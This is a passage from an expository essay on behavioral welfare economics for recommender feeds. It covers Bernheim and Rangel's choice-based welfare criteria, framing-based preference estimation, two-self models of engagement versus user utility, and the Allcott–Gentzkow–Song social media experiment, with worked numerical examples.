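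For a consumer who gives extra weight to the present and spreads a budget over time, this exclusion makes the best plan the one the consumer would choose at the very start. This doesn't show that planning ahead is better, only that we know too little about the consumer's later points of view to overrule the first. Nobody can choose past consumption, so later choices never reveal how the consumer would then trade it against present and future consumption.

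The result also doesn't hold for a single item. Suppose the user picks the article a day ahead, then makes one binding choice of the clip in the evening. Both are single decisions, so both stay in the domain, and the article and the clip remain unranked.

Bernheim and Rangel also consider keeping only simple choices, such as those between two items, on the theory that people understand them better. A platform could easily run such comparisons. But pairwise choices can form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), so a designer who kept only those could end up with no best item.

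### Choices about choices

Bernheim and Rangel argue that a meta-choice, their term for a choice between choices, can't determine which of a user's choices count. Their argument applies to the setting many apps have for turning off autoplay, even though it seems natural to treat that setting as the user's own judgment of how they spend their evenings.

In their notation, the user faces the same items X under autoplay, (X, d₁), or as a list, (X, d₂). Letting the user pick between these layouts creates a third situation, (X, d₃), where d₃ means "first choose a layout, then choose an item". The settings page is another ancillary condition, with its own wording and default, and the choice made there is one more piece of evidence. Adding (X, d₃) to the domain can remove rankings from P∗ but can't add any.

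A user may queue an article a day ahead and then pick a clip when the evening comes. A choice about which of these decisions should govern has to come before the evening, away from the temptation. But the two sides already disagree about whether to trust choices made in advance. A user who turns autoplay off at lunch favors the queue, but they are away from the temptation, just as they were when they made the queue. At eleven at night, halfway through a series, the same user might leave autoplay on.

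The setting can resolve the conflict only if the designer also disregards the evening choice. That ranks the settings page above the feed, and nothing in the user's choices justifies the ranking. The designer could ask the user which of the two should prevail, but the answer would be another choice that needs the same justification, and so on without end. The answers might also contradict each other. In a later version of the argument, Bernheim says that if two of three presentations lead to the same choice, that doesn't show that something is wrong with the third.

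A user's setting doesn't prove that the evening choice was a mistake, but a platform may still have good reasons to obey the setting, such as having promised to.

### Bernheim's later definition of a mistake

In Bernheim's 2016 framework, the evaluator first identifies the choices that deserve deference and then computes P∗ from them. If those choices still conflict, the evaluator accepts the ambiguity. An evaluator who assumes a single true preference must instead keep finding reasons to exclude choices until the rest are consistent.

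For the first step, Bernheim separates direct judgments, which concern the things a person ultimately cares about, from indirect judgments, which concern the means of getting them. In his example, Norma must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears, and she takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas. Nobody else is in a position to correct her judgment about fruit, which is direct, but her judgment about the boxes is indirect and rests on an error. A user who chooses a video by its thumbnail or an article by its headline is also making an indirect judgment, and can be mistaken about the content.

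Many economists define a mistake as a choice that goes against the person's true preferences. Bernheim points out that this is circular if we also infer true preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes. His own definition has two conditions:

1. The person's understanding of the options or their consequences conflicts with information they had. He calls this characterization failure.
2. The person would choose another of the available options in a setting where that failure doesn't occur.

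The second condition matters because people can be right for the wrong reason. If Norma also likes pears more than apples, taking the yellow box was not a mistake, even though she expected bananas.

Regret alone is not a reason to exclude a choice from those that count. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had taken the apples, she may have changed her mind. If she says she had forgotten about the pears and would otherwise have taken the red box, she has identified a mistake. A platform should word its surveys so that the answers distinguish these two cases. A user who says "I wish I had gone to bed" has given no reason to exclude last night's viewing, but one who says "I thought it was ten minutes long, and I'd have skipped it otherwise" has.

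Giving in to temptation doesn't disqualify a choice either. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) argues that people who call a choice weak-willed are usually disagreeing with the person's goals at that moment, not finding an error in how the person pursued them. On this view, a user who knows what the clips are and how late it is, and keeps watching, has made a choice that counts. Many critics of autoplay will find this too permissive. If autoplay works mainly through temptation, the evening choices stay in the domain and P∗ again ranks one pair in six.

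The definition leads to usable tests. Bernheim describes an experiment with Ambuehl and Lusardi in which people valued the same investment under two descriptions. One version might offer $10 growing at 6 percent a day for 15 days, and the other $24 in 15 days, which is the same amount apart from rounding. If someone values the two differently and also fails a test on compound interest, the evaluator has grounds to discard their valuation of the first version and keep their valuation of the second.

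A video service could copy this design by showing some users only a "next episode" button and others the same button with the time the episode will end. It could also ask a sample of users, before they decide, when they think the episode will end. If those who guess too early a time stop more often when they see the real one, that would be good evidence that some of them continue by mistake when the time isn't shown. If users guess correctly and watch anyway, the test gives no reason to exclude their choices.

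Designers who educate users may not make them better off. In the experiment, the main lesson improved people's understanding of compound interest and raised valuations that had probably been too low, but it did not increase their overall welfare. People responded to the lesson's motivational parts and not its substance, so they adjusted their valuations indiscriminately. A "time for a break?" message could similarly reduce viewing as much among people who knew what they were doing as among those who had lost track of time.

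Bernheim applies the same standard to a study by Chetty, Looney and Kroft, who found that shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax. Their welfare analysis relies on the choices people made with the tax on the tag. However, a survey in the same study found that shoppers already knew about the tax. The new tags may have changed what shoppers thought about, for instance by reminding them that some of the money went to the government. Bernheim concludes that the researchers assert a mistake without proving one. Someone who calls a plain list of titles the neutral way to show a feed, and autoplay the distortion, would likewise need to prove that autoplay leads users to make mistakes.

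### Users whose choice does not depend on the layout

Bernheim's tests require evidence about what people understood. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, propose a method that needs only data on choices, provided that different people saw the options presented in different ways. The method relies on people who would choose the same option under either presentation, and assumes that they prefer it.

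Suppose a platform randomly assigns users to two layouts and offers everyone the same clip and the same article. With autoplay, which cues up the clip, 80 percent pick the clip. From a plain list, 50 percent do. Everyone else picks the article. Suppose also that autoplay only ever pushes people toward the clip, an assumption that Goldin and Reck call frame monotonicity. Then:

- Anyone who picks the clip from the list would also pick it with autoplay, so 50 percent always pick the clip.
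- Anyone who picks the article despite autoplay would also pick it from the list, so 20 percent always pick the article.
- The remaining 30 percent switch with the layout.

Among the consistent users, the share who prefer the clip is

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.20) ≈ 71 percent.

Because the platform assigned the layouts at random, the two groups are alike on average. It can therefore combine the 50 percent from one group with the 20 percent from the other without observing anyone under both layouts.

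The choices don't show what the switchers prefer. The share of all users who prefer the clip could be anywhere from 50 percent, if every switcher prefers the article, to 80 percent, if every switcher prefers the clip. To apply the 71 percent to everyone, the platform has to assume that whether a user switches is unrelated to which item the user prefers. Goldin and Reck call this consistency independence and expect it to fail in many applications. Education, for example, might affect both what people like and how easily a default sways them. The assumption also fails if clip lovers feel strongly and article lovers only mildly, because autoplay will then sway mostly article lovers, and 71 percent will be too high.

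This gap matters because the better layout depends on what the switchers prefer. Consistent users get the same item under either layout, so the choice doesn't affect them if we ignore the effort of resisting autoplay. Autoplay gives more people the item they prefer only if more than half of the switchers prefer the clip. Under consistency independence, 71 percent of them do, so autoplay is better by this measure. Without that assumption, we can't tell from the test which layout is better. Even if we knew every switcher's preference, we still wouldn't know how much each person gains or loses. Goldin and Reck measure that by observing choices at different prices, which a free feed doesn't have.

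A platform can learn about switchers by making some of them consistent. Suppose it adds a three-second pause before anyone can choose, in both layouts, and the clip's share becomes 72 percent with autoplay and 54 percent from the list. Now 54 percent of users always pick the clip, 28 percent always pick the article and 18 percent switch. The pause has made 12 percent of users consistent, 4 percent choosing the clip and 8 percent the article, so two-thirds of these former switchers prefer the article. If the remaining switchers are similar, the list is the better layout, which is the opposite of what consistency independence implied. This method works only if the pause makes nobody more susceptible to the layout and doesn't change which item anyone prefers.

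Goldin and Reck apply their method to data from an American firm that began enrolling new employees in its 401(k) retirement plan automatically in 1998. The share of new employees who joined rose from 49 to 86 percent. The method classes 63 percent of employees as consistent, and 78 percent of those as preferring to join. Groups with more consistent employees also had a stronger preference for joining, which is evidence against consistency independence. Matching switchers to consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race suggests that 71 percent of the switchers preferred to join. The figure is 56 percent under a model in which people ignore the default only when enough is at stake, so by either estimate automatic enrollment gave most switchers what they preferred.

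In their hypothetical online example, an internet company asks customers for permission to use their data for advertising. If 40 percent agree under opt-in and 65 percent under opt-out, about 53 percent of the consistent customers prefer to give permission.

Platforms can readily use the method because their routine A/B tests already assign presentations at random. The assumption that autoplay pushes everyone in the same direction is harder to guarantee, since some users may pick the article because they resent having the clip cued up. If such users exist, the 71 percent becomes a minimum for the consistent group, and the range for all users widens to between 30 and 100 percent. A majority could then prefer the article even though at least half of users chose the clip under each layout.

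The method also misses any bias that both layouts share. If the whole test takes place late at night, some users may pick the clip under either layout only because they are tired, and the method would count them as preferring it. Bernheim raises a different doubt, which is whether every switcher has one stable preference to discover. A switcher may sincerely judge the clip better in one layout and the article better in the other. Goldin and Reck allow for this possibility, since someone who thinks switchers have no preference worth following can stop at the 71 percent.

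For a personalized feed, the hardest problem is that each user in an A/B test usually sees only one layout. The test shows that 30 percent of users switch but not which ones. A user who picked the clip with autoplay might be a switcher or might always pick it, so the platform can't tell whether P∗ ranks the two items for that user. Showing the same people both layouts on different days may not solve this. By the second day the user has already watched the clip, and Goldin and Reck note that the order in which people see two presentations can affect their choices.

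## A model of the user as two selves

Bernheim and Rangel start from conflicting choices and ask which ones should count. Kleinberg and colleagues instead start from a theory of why the choices conflict. Their mathematical model of a feed builds on their example of the party host who keeps refilling the bowl of chips. The platform in the model has no goal except its users' welfare, but it sees only how long each session lasts, so it treats longer sessions as a sign of happier users.

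### How a session unfolds

The user in the model consists of two decision-makers. A reflective self looks ahead, and an impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- *W* is what the user would have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
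- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item before the reflective self can consider leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's moreishness, a word usually applied to snacks.

A session has two phases. During the first, the reflective self is still enjoying the content. It has had enough with probability 1 − *q* after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Each item adds *v* and subtracts *W*, so the average total gain is (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*). The impulsive self makes no difference yet, because the user would continue anyway.

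The second phase begins once the reflective self has had enough. If the last item did not hook the impulsive self, the user leaves at once. With probability *p* the user watches at least one more item, with probability *p*² at least two more, and so on. The expected number of extra items is therefore

*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p*/(1 − *p*).

The reflective self gets nothing from these items, and each still costs *W*. Adding the two phases gives

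expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It can't control what happens late in a session, but it knows the average value of a visit and stays away if that value is negative, in which case utility and session length are both zero.

### Equal session lengths, unequal utility

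Suppose *v* = 3 and *W* = 1. In the first three rows below, *q* stays at 0.5 and the content becomes more moreish. In the last row, there is no impulsive self and *q* rises to 2/3, so the content stays interesting for longer.

| *p* | *q* | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
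| 0 | 2/3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Starting from the first row, a platform could lengthen sessions from two items to three by raising *p* to 0.5 or by raising *q* to 2/3. An A/B test of session length would show the same increase in both cases, but raising *p* would reduce the user's utility by a quarter, while raising *q* would increase it by half. A browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed purely for the user's benefit would also be unable to distinguish the two changes if it used only engagement data.

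If the platform keeps raising *p*, sessions lengthen until *p* reaches 0.8, where a visit is worth nothing to the user. Above that, the user quits, and session length drops from six items to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the platform can change only *p*. Session length rises with *p* for as long as the user keeps coming, so the longest sessions occur where utility has fallen to zero. The platform's metrics would therefore improve steadily until the user quit.

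A platform shouldn't necessarily make its content as easy to leave as possible, because what hooks people may also be what they enjoy. Suppose that value rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 3 + 2*p*, with *q* still at 0.5. Utility is 4 at *p* = 0 and reaches its maximum of 5 at *p* = 0.5, where one item in three is unwanted. Maximizing session length would still raise *p* too far, to about 0.88, where sessions last 9.5 items and utility is again zero.

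A platform can lengthen sessions while making users worse off even when the impulsive self plays no part (*p* = 0). A short tutorial with *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.5 holds a user for two items and gives them a utility of 4. If the platform replaces it with a padded series in which *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.75, the user needs longer to get what they came for, so the session doubles to four items while utility falls to 2.

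Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever maximizing engagement fails users in the model, the content that maximizes engagement is either more moreish than the best content or holds users' interest for longer but gives them less value per item. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing utility. A designer therefore needs to find out what kind of content the platform has.

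### Data that would separate the cases

Surveys are one source of evidence about user satisfaction. Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, but they could still train on engagement and use the answers to decide how far to trust it. The simplest check is whether changes that lengthen sessions also raise reported satisfaction.

A platform could also compare satisfaction after short and long sessions. In the model, if *p* exceeds *q*, average utility eventually falls as sessions get longer, because most of the later items are unwanted. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5 in the example, average utility is 2.0 for one-item sessions, 2.2 for two items, 0.9 for six and −2.3 for ten.

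The opposite pattern, in which users report more satisfaction after longer sessions, can occur even when they would be better off if *p* were zero. This happens when *p* and *q* are both 0.5, which makes average utility 1.5 + 0.5*t* for a session of *t* items. Average utility rises with length because longer sessions tend to be the ones in which the user wanted more in the first place.

Another option is to ask people how much they wanted to watch and compare their answers with the logs. If they wanted two items and watched six, then *p*/(1 − *p*) = 4, so *p* = 0.8. However, Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making it the goal to minimize unwanted time. Unwanted time is zero for anyone who never opens the app, and in the example where value rises with moreishness, users are best off with some unwanted time.

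The number of visitors can also distinguish a rise in *p* from a rise in *q*, which session length cannot, and counting them requires no survey. Suppose *W* varies evenly from 0 to 3 across the platform's potential users because their alternatives differ in value. At *q* = 0.5, everyone visits when *p* = 0, two-thirds visit when *p* = 0.5, and one-third visit when *p* = 0.8. Over that range, average session length among visitors triples from two items to six, but total viewing doesn't change. If the platform instead raises *q* to 2/3 and keeps *p* at zero, sessions last three items and everyone still visits.

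This depends on people knowing what they will give up by visiting. Users who underestimate how long they will stay will keep coming back, and the problem won't show up in the count. It also misses people who never decided to visit, such as those who come across a video embedded in another site.

Changes to the interface can also provide evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break as an item with low moreishness and low value that leaves the user's appetite for content mostly intact. In their model, mixing two kinds of item averages the items' parameters. Suppose one item in five becomes a break with *p* = 0, *q* = 0.9 and *v* = 0. If the original content had *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5, average session length falls from 6 to about 4.2 and utility rises from 0 to about 1.6. If the original content had *p* = 0 instead, the breaks only lower utility, from 4 to about 3.3. So if many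 users leave as soon as a break appears, the content is probably moreish.

Autoplay works in the other direction, by making the reflective self less likely to regain control. If it lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. But this inference depends on an assumption about what autoplay does. Turning autoplay off shortened sessions in the Netflix experiment. If autoplay only raises *p*, the lost minutes were unwanted. If it also saves viewers unwanted effort, it raises *v* too, and its overall effect could be good. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions come from the designer's intuition and can't be derived from the data alone.

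Kleinberg and colleagues also extend the model to screens that offer several items at once. A longer list gives the reflective self better options, but it increases the chance that an item tempts the impulsive self first. If each item independently does so with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one does rises to 67 percent with five items and 89 percent with ten. Platforms that choose list length by engagement will therefore tend to show too many items, although the paper includes a constructed example in which they show too few.

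Users can also try to teach the platform what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies a version of the two-self model in which the reflective self decides whether to open an item and the impulsive self decides how long to stay. Suppose clips hold a user for ten minutes and articles for four. To make clips less engaging than articles, the user has to refuse more than 60 percent of them, giving up whatever pleasure those clips would have brought. This is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and the rest get what the platform would have served anyway. Adding a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on a button that brings no other benefit, greatly reduces how far ahead users need to look.

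### Enrichment and temptation

Anwar and colleagues draw on the two-self model but ask which item a user picks, where Kleinberg and colleagues ask how long the user stays. They give each item two scores for each user. Enrichment, *e*, is the value the user gets from consuming the item, and temptation, *t*, is its immediate appeal apart from that value. The user picks whichever available option has the highest

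choice score = λ*e* + (1 − λ)*t*,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the user gives to enrichment when choosing.

Anwar and colleagues give each user a single λ for choosing. If we let it vary with the setting, one pair of scores per item is enough to reproduce all three rankings in the four-item example:

| Item | Enrichment | Temptation | Evening, λ = 0.25 | Morning, λ = 0.65 | Day ahead, λ = 1 |
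|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 8 | 0 | 2 | 5.2 | 8 |
| Friend's update | 6 | 4 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 6 |
| Clip | 3 | 8 | 6.75 | 4.75 | 3 |
| Outrage post | 0 | 8 | 6 | 2.8 | 0 |

On this account the user has had one set of values all along, and the settings differ only in how much temptation interferes.

It might seem that the platform should simply recommend the article. But users can ignore a recommendation and do something else, as one of the researchers did with *Lawrence of Arabia*. Anwar and colleagues therefore maximize consumed enrichment, which is the total enrichment of whatever the user ends up doing, on the platform or off it. If the platform recommends one item, the expected result is

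P(user picks the item) × *e* + P(user does something else) × average enrichment of the alternatives.

Suppose that in the evening the choice scores of the user's alternatives follow a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and that the alternatives have an average enrichment of 1, perhaps because the main one is another app. The user would pick the article only 2 percent of the time, so recommending it yields an average enrichment of about 1.2. The user would almost always pick the clip, but recommending it yields only 3.0. Recommending the friend's update yields the most, about 4.5, because the update is enriching and the user would pick it 69 percent of the time.

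If the alternative is instead sleep, with an enrichment of 7 and the same pull, the article becomes the best recommendation because the user will probably ignore it and go to bed. It yields just over 7.0, compared with 6.3 for the update and 3.0 for the clip. A platform that maximizes engagement would never choose an item because the user is likely to ignore it.

Anwar and colleagues prove that a greedy policy, which recommends the item with the highest expected result in each round, is the best policy over many rounds. The platform does not have to plan ahead, because moving the best item to the front of a plan never lowers the total. The proof assumes the platform knows everything about the user and the alternatives except which alternative is available at that moment.

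Extra recommendations can do harm in this model. If the screen shows the update and the clip together in the evening, the user takes the clip and gets 3 instead of 6. Moving the clip to the bottom wouldn't help, because the user considers everything on the screen, so the platform would have to leave it out. The model is therefore more useful for deciding what a feed should include than for ordering a fixed list. Anwar and colleagues say it suits services like YouTube and Netflix better than social feeds, where people consume most posts as soon as they see them.

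### Estimating the split

Nobody observes enrichment or temptation directly. Anwar and colleagues estimate them by combining choices with ratings, on the assumption that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they pick it. Suppose the weight on enrichment is 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings, and that the platform has worked out both scores for an item. Then

*e* = (3 × rating score − choice score)/2.

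The clip has a rating score of 4.25 and a choice score of 6.75, which gives *e* = 3, as in the table. For a given rating, the harder an item is to resist, the lower its estimated enrichment.

The platform doesn't know the weights, and a different pair would fit the same rating and choice scores but split them differently. The algorithm estimates the weights together with the items' scores. It represents each user and item by a few numbers and adjusts them until its predictions match the ratings and choices in the data. It also needs data on when users left for something else, and it assumes that the pull of the alternatives follows a normal distribution. The platform would have to find out how enriching those alternatives are on average, perhaps with a short survey about life away from the app.

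Anwar and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated users choosing among 250 items and various outside activities. They compared it with recommending by enrichment alone, temptation alone, ratings or clicks. Users consumed the most enrichment under their method in every scenario they report, even when it had to estimate the scores from past data. When the outside activities were more tempting and less enriching than the platform's items, recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings, because it at least kept users away from those activities.

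A second test used MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million film ratings. It records what people thought of films but not which recommendations they saw, so the researchers simulated the missing choices. They assumed that the ratings reflected enrichment alone, fitted their model, treated the fitted values as the truth, and simulated 50 more rounds of viewing. Their method again came first. In both tests the simulated users behaved as the model assumes, so the results show that the method works if the model is right, but not that real viewers would be better off.

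The model is still quite useful to a designer as a working rule. It produces a number for every item, which a platform could use to select recommendations, and it has a clear implication for evening clips.

### Which self's preferences count

The models provide grounds for criticizing engagement because each treats one side of the user as the real one. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly take the reflective self's preferences to be the person's actual preferences and the impulsive self's to be an obstacle. In their model, the impulsive self has its own values for items, but these only determine whether the user continues and never count toward utility.

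If they did count, the conclusion could reverse. If each item in the second phase gave the user 2 units of pleasure but otherwise lowered utility by 1, utility in the first three rows of the session table would be 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*), which rises from 4 to 5 to 8. The platform that maximized session length would then be right to do so, even though the user's behavior would be the same.

*Recommended Selves* (2026) gives a reason to side with the reflective self. It argues that a recommender should respect second-order desires (desires about what to want), which behavioral signals track poorly. Someone who watches a video may think such videos are a waste of time and wish for a different kind. On this view, watch time barely counts as a decision. The paper also cites an experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found clear self-control problems in phone use.

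Anwar and colleagues deny that their recommender is paternalistic, because designing any recommender means choosing which self to serve. They suggest letting users choose at sign-up between their recommender and one based on engagement. In a two-self model, they predict, everyone would choose theirs, since the reflective self makes that choice. But this prediction weakens their suggestion, because the choice is then a meta-choice, like turning autoplay off at lunch, and Bernheim and Rangel don't let meta-choices settle such conflicts.

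Under their standard, if a user plans to stop after two items and then watches a third, P∗ ranks neither stopping nor continuing above the other. An evaluator would have to exclude the impulsive self's choices to reach Kleinberg and colleagues' conclusion.

Whether an evaluator can exclude the impulsive self's choices depends on what that self represents. In the model, it moves on to the next item before the user has considered leaving. If real users continue because it doesn't occur to them that they could stop, an evaluator can exclude the choice as a failure of attention, but if they knowingly give in to temptation, the choice counts. Both kinds of user produce the same *p* and the same session length.

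Bernheim objects more broadly that deferring to one self over another is an "arbitrary external subjective judgment", and he shows that different accounts of a person's real preferences can fit the same choices.

Suppose an extra clip brings pleasure worth 3 tonight and tiredness worth −5 tomorrow, and the user gives half weight to everything after the current day. In the evening, the clip is worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the user watches it. A day earlier, the pleasure and the tiredness are both in the future and get half weight, so the clip is worth 1.5 − 2.5 = −1 and the user plans to skip it.

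Many economists would call the extra weight on the present a bias. They would apply the long-run criterion, which judges welfare by the preferences a person holds about the future, without that extra weight. The clip is then worth 3 − 5 = −2, and watching it is a mistake. But perhaps the user really cares half as much about each day as about the day before it. In that case, the clip is worth 1.5 − 1.25 = 0.25 when seen from a day earlier, and the user's mistake was planning to skip it because they worried too much about a distant morning.

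We can't tell from choices which account is right, and some critics doubt that there is a true underlying preference for either account to describe. P∗ would rank skipping the clip above watching it only if the harm from tiredness were greater than 6, because the user would then skip it in the evening too.

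## An experiment that measured unwanted screen time

In the two-self model, the unwanted part of a session depends on numbers that the modeler picks. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) used an experiment with about 2,000 American adults to measure this part. They paid some people to use social media less and gave some a tool for limiting their own use. From the results, they estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of the group's time on social media.

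### The bonus and the limits

The experiment ran from March to July 2020. Allcott and colleagues recruited people through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not mention phones or social media, and analyzed the 1,933 who completed the study. Participants were between 18 and 64, used Android phones, and installed an app called Phone Dashboard, which recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The study covers Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent 153 minutes a day on these, a little under half of their screen time. Browsers account for 44 of those minutes, so "social media" is a loose label for the total.

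A randomly chosen quarter of participants received a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. While the bonus lasted, they used the six apps 56 minutes less per day than the others, a drop of 39 percent. They still used them 19 minutes less per day in the three weeks after it ended, and 12 minutes less per day in the three weeks after that. This persistence suggests that social media use is partly habitual.

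Separately, 60 percent of participants could set daily limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Once a limit ran out, the app closed. Some people could extend the limit at once, some had to wait up to 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all. Limits were optional, but 78 percent still had limits tight enough to matter in the last three weeks of the study. Access to the tool reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks, though about half of that time went to other apps on the phone.

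The limits people chose would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day. The actual drop was smaller, mainly because people extended their limits when they reached them. These extensions are choice reversals like those in the four-item example, since people made one decision a day ahead and the opposite one on the day.

Allcott and colleagues also asked people to predict their use over the next three weeks, after reminding them of their recent use and offering a reward for accuracy. People with neither the bonus nor the limits underestimated their use by an average of 6 minutes a day, or about 4 percent. They mostly knew how much they would use their phones, so these errors give little reason to exclude their choices.

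The evidence of a mistake about habits is better. Participants correctly predicted that the bonus would keep their use down after it ended. Yet those who knew three weeks ahead that they would get the bonus barely cut back before it started, although cutting back early would have made it easier to earn. They seem to know that use builds a habit but to choose as if it didn't, which is close to what Bernheim calls characterization failure.

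### From the experiment to 31 percent

The 31 percent comes from a model of how people choose. Let *x* be a person's daily hours on the six apps and *s* a stock of past use that represents habit. In the moment, the person picks *x* to maximize

*u*(*x*, *s*) + γ*x*,

where γ is temptation, measured in dollars per hour. The same person choosing in advance would maximize *u* alone. Allcott and colleagues assume that the value of another hour falls in a straight line as use rises, which gives

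*x* = (ζ*s* + ξ + γ)/(−η).

Here ξ is the person's underlying taste for the apps, η is the slope of the line, and ζ is how much past use raises the value of further use. Habit carries over from one three-week period to the next at rate ρ, so the next period's stock is ρ(*s* + *x*).

The experiment supplies the numbers:

- The bonus of $2.50 an hour cut use by 55.9 minutes, or 0.93 hours, so η = −2.50/0.93 ≈ −2.68. Each further daily hour is worth $2.68 less than the one before.
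- The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes, or 0.405 hours, in their first three weeks. If they removed all temptation, γ = 2.68 × 0.405 ≈ $1.09 an hour.
- The rate at which the bonus's effect faded gives ρ ≈ 0.30 and ζ ≈ 3.08.

When use is steady, the habit stock settles at ρ*x*/(1 − ρ). Removing temptation for good would then reduce use by

γ/(−η − ζρ/(1 − ρ)) = 1.09/(2.68 − 1.31) ≈ 0.80 hours,

which is 48 minutes, or 31 percent of 153.

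About half of the 48 minutes is the drop that the limits produced directly. The other half comes from the model's assumption that using the apps less weakens the habit, which reduces use further. If that is right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost motivation, or that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments. The 16 percent drop is therefore better supported than the 31 percent figure.

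The temptation estimate, γ, has a 95 percent confidence interval of $0.88 to $1.30 an hour. Varying γ across that range, with everything else fixed, raises the share of unwanted use from about 25 to 37 percent. The habit estimates are less precise, with an interval for ρ of 0.11 to 0.49.

The assumption that limits remove all temptation matters even more. People with access to limits still said they would ideally have used their phones 9.5 percent less, compared with 15 percent for people without access. Allcott and colleagues calculate from these answers that the limits may have removed less than 40 percent of temptation, which would put γ at $2.82 an hour. With that value, the formula above makes 124 of the 153 daily minutes unwanted. Estimates of γ based on what people would pay for the bonus or the limits mostly fall between $1.40 and $2.10. The published 31 percent is thus near the low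 end of what the data could support, though the surveys walked people through setting the limits, which may have encouraged people to use them.

Unwanted screen time also varies widely around the average. *Digital addiction*, a Brookings Institution policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

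### Later estimates

The 2026 brief repeats the 31 percent figure using the 2020 data, and it warns that short video has grown greatly since then. *Just One More Clip* (Bao, 2025) separately estimates unplanned viewing of short video, using a drama of 80 one-minute episodes on an American mobile platform where viewers unlock episodes with tokens. Larger packages cost less per token, so someone who buys one small package after another probably meant to stop each time. Judging by their purchases, paying viewers planned to watch for 28 minutes on average but watched for 51, so about 45 percent of their viewing was unplanned.

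Viewers who are unsure about a new drama also have a good reason to start with a small package, but that reason should weaken as they get to know it. Bao finds no such change. Among people who had bought the smallest package, 69 percent bought more tokens at the next opportunity, and the figure was similar however many episodes they had seen.

The 45 percent isn't directly comparable with the 31 percent, because Bao measures departures from a plan. Participants in the 2020 experiment expected most of their excess use, and the unpredicted part was only about 4 percent. Bao also estimates much stronger temptation, worth 19 cents a minute ($11.40 an hour) and lasting 4.7 minutes on average. The difference may be due to the format, the paying audience or the method, but the two studies don't show which.

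Bao's model suggests some design changes. Someone who feels tempted for five minutes may turn down a 12-minute video, expecting to lose interest before it ends, but each one-minute clip in a series renews the temptation. In simulations, a two-minute break before each token purchase removes about a quarter of the loss from temptation.

### Where the long-run criterion enters

The 48 minutes are a prediction of how much less people would use the apps if their choices in the moment matched the ones they make in advance. Counting those minutes as a loss requires the long-run criterion, which measures welfare by the advance preferences.

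Economists usually state the criterion for a model in which a person at time *t* values a stream of consumption *c* as

*u*(*c*ₜ) + β[δ*u*(*c*ₜ₊₁) + δ²*u*(*c*ₜ₊₂) + …].

The factor δ represents ordinary patience, and a β below 1 gives the present extra weight. As Bernheim and Rangel describe it, the long-run criterion keeps δ and drops β. The equivalent in the phone model is to keep *u* and drop γ.

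Under that criterion, Allcott and colleagues can put a price on overuse. Leaving habits aside, temptation adds 0.405 hours a day. Judged by the person's advance preferences, the first moment of that extra time is worth zero and the last is worth −$1.09 an hour. The loss is therefore ½ × 0.405 × 1.09 ≈ $0.22 a day, or $4.62 over three weeks. This is close to the $4.20 that participants would have given up, on average, to keep the limits for three weeks. In the 2026 brief, the loss scaled up to the United States is $20.3 billion a year. Individual platforms may still provide between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, according to the brief, so overuse doesn't make an app harmful overall.

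Bao's method gives a much larger loss of $10.2 billion a month from TikTok alone, about six times as much per year. That figure comes from applying the drama model to TikTok, so it depends heavily on whether the two kinds of viewing are alike.

If the evaluator instead counts temptation as part of what the person values, the value of those 0.405 hours rises by 0.405 × $1.09 ≈ $0.44, from a loss of $0.22 to a gain of $0.22.

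Evidence other than the choices themselves gives the advance preferences limited support. People who received the bonus reported slightly better well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

### Two bounds on compensation

Bernheim and Rangel offer a way to put money values on changes without choosing between the two perspectives. In standard economics, the compensating variation of a change is the payment that would just make up for it, and it is negative if the person would pay for the change. When choices conflict, there are two such payments. One is the smallest payment at which the person unambiguously chooses the new situation, and the other is the smallest at which they no longer unambiguously choose the old one.

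Let *x* be what the person picks before the change, and *y*(*m*) what they pick after it when they also receive a payment *m*. Then

CV-A = the lowest *m* such that *y*(*m*′) P∗ *x* for every payment *m*′ above it

CV-B = the highest *m* such that *x* P∗ *y*(*m*′) for every payment *m*′ below it.

The change is an unambiguous gain above CV-A and an unambiguous loss below CV-B. Between them, P∗ does not rank the two situations.

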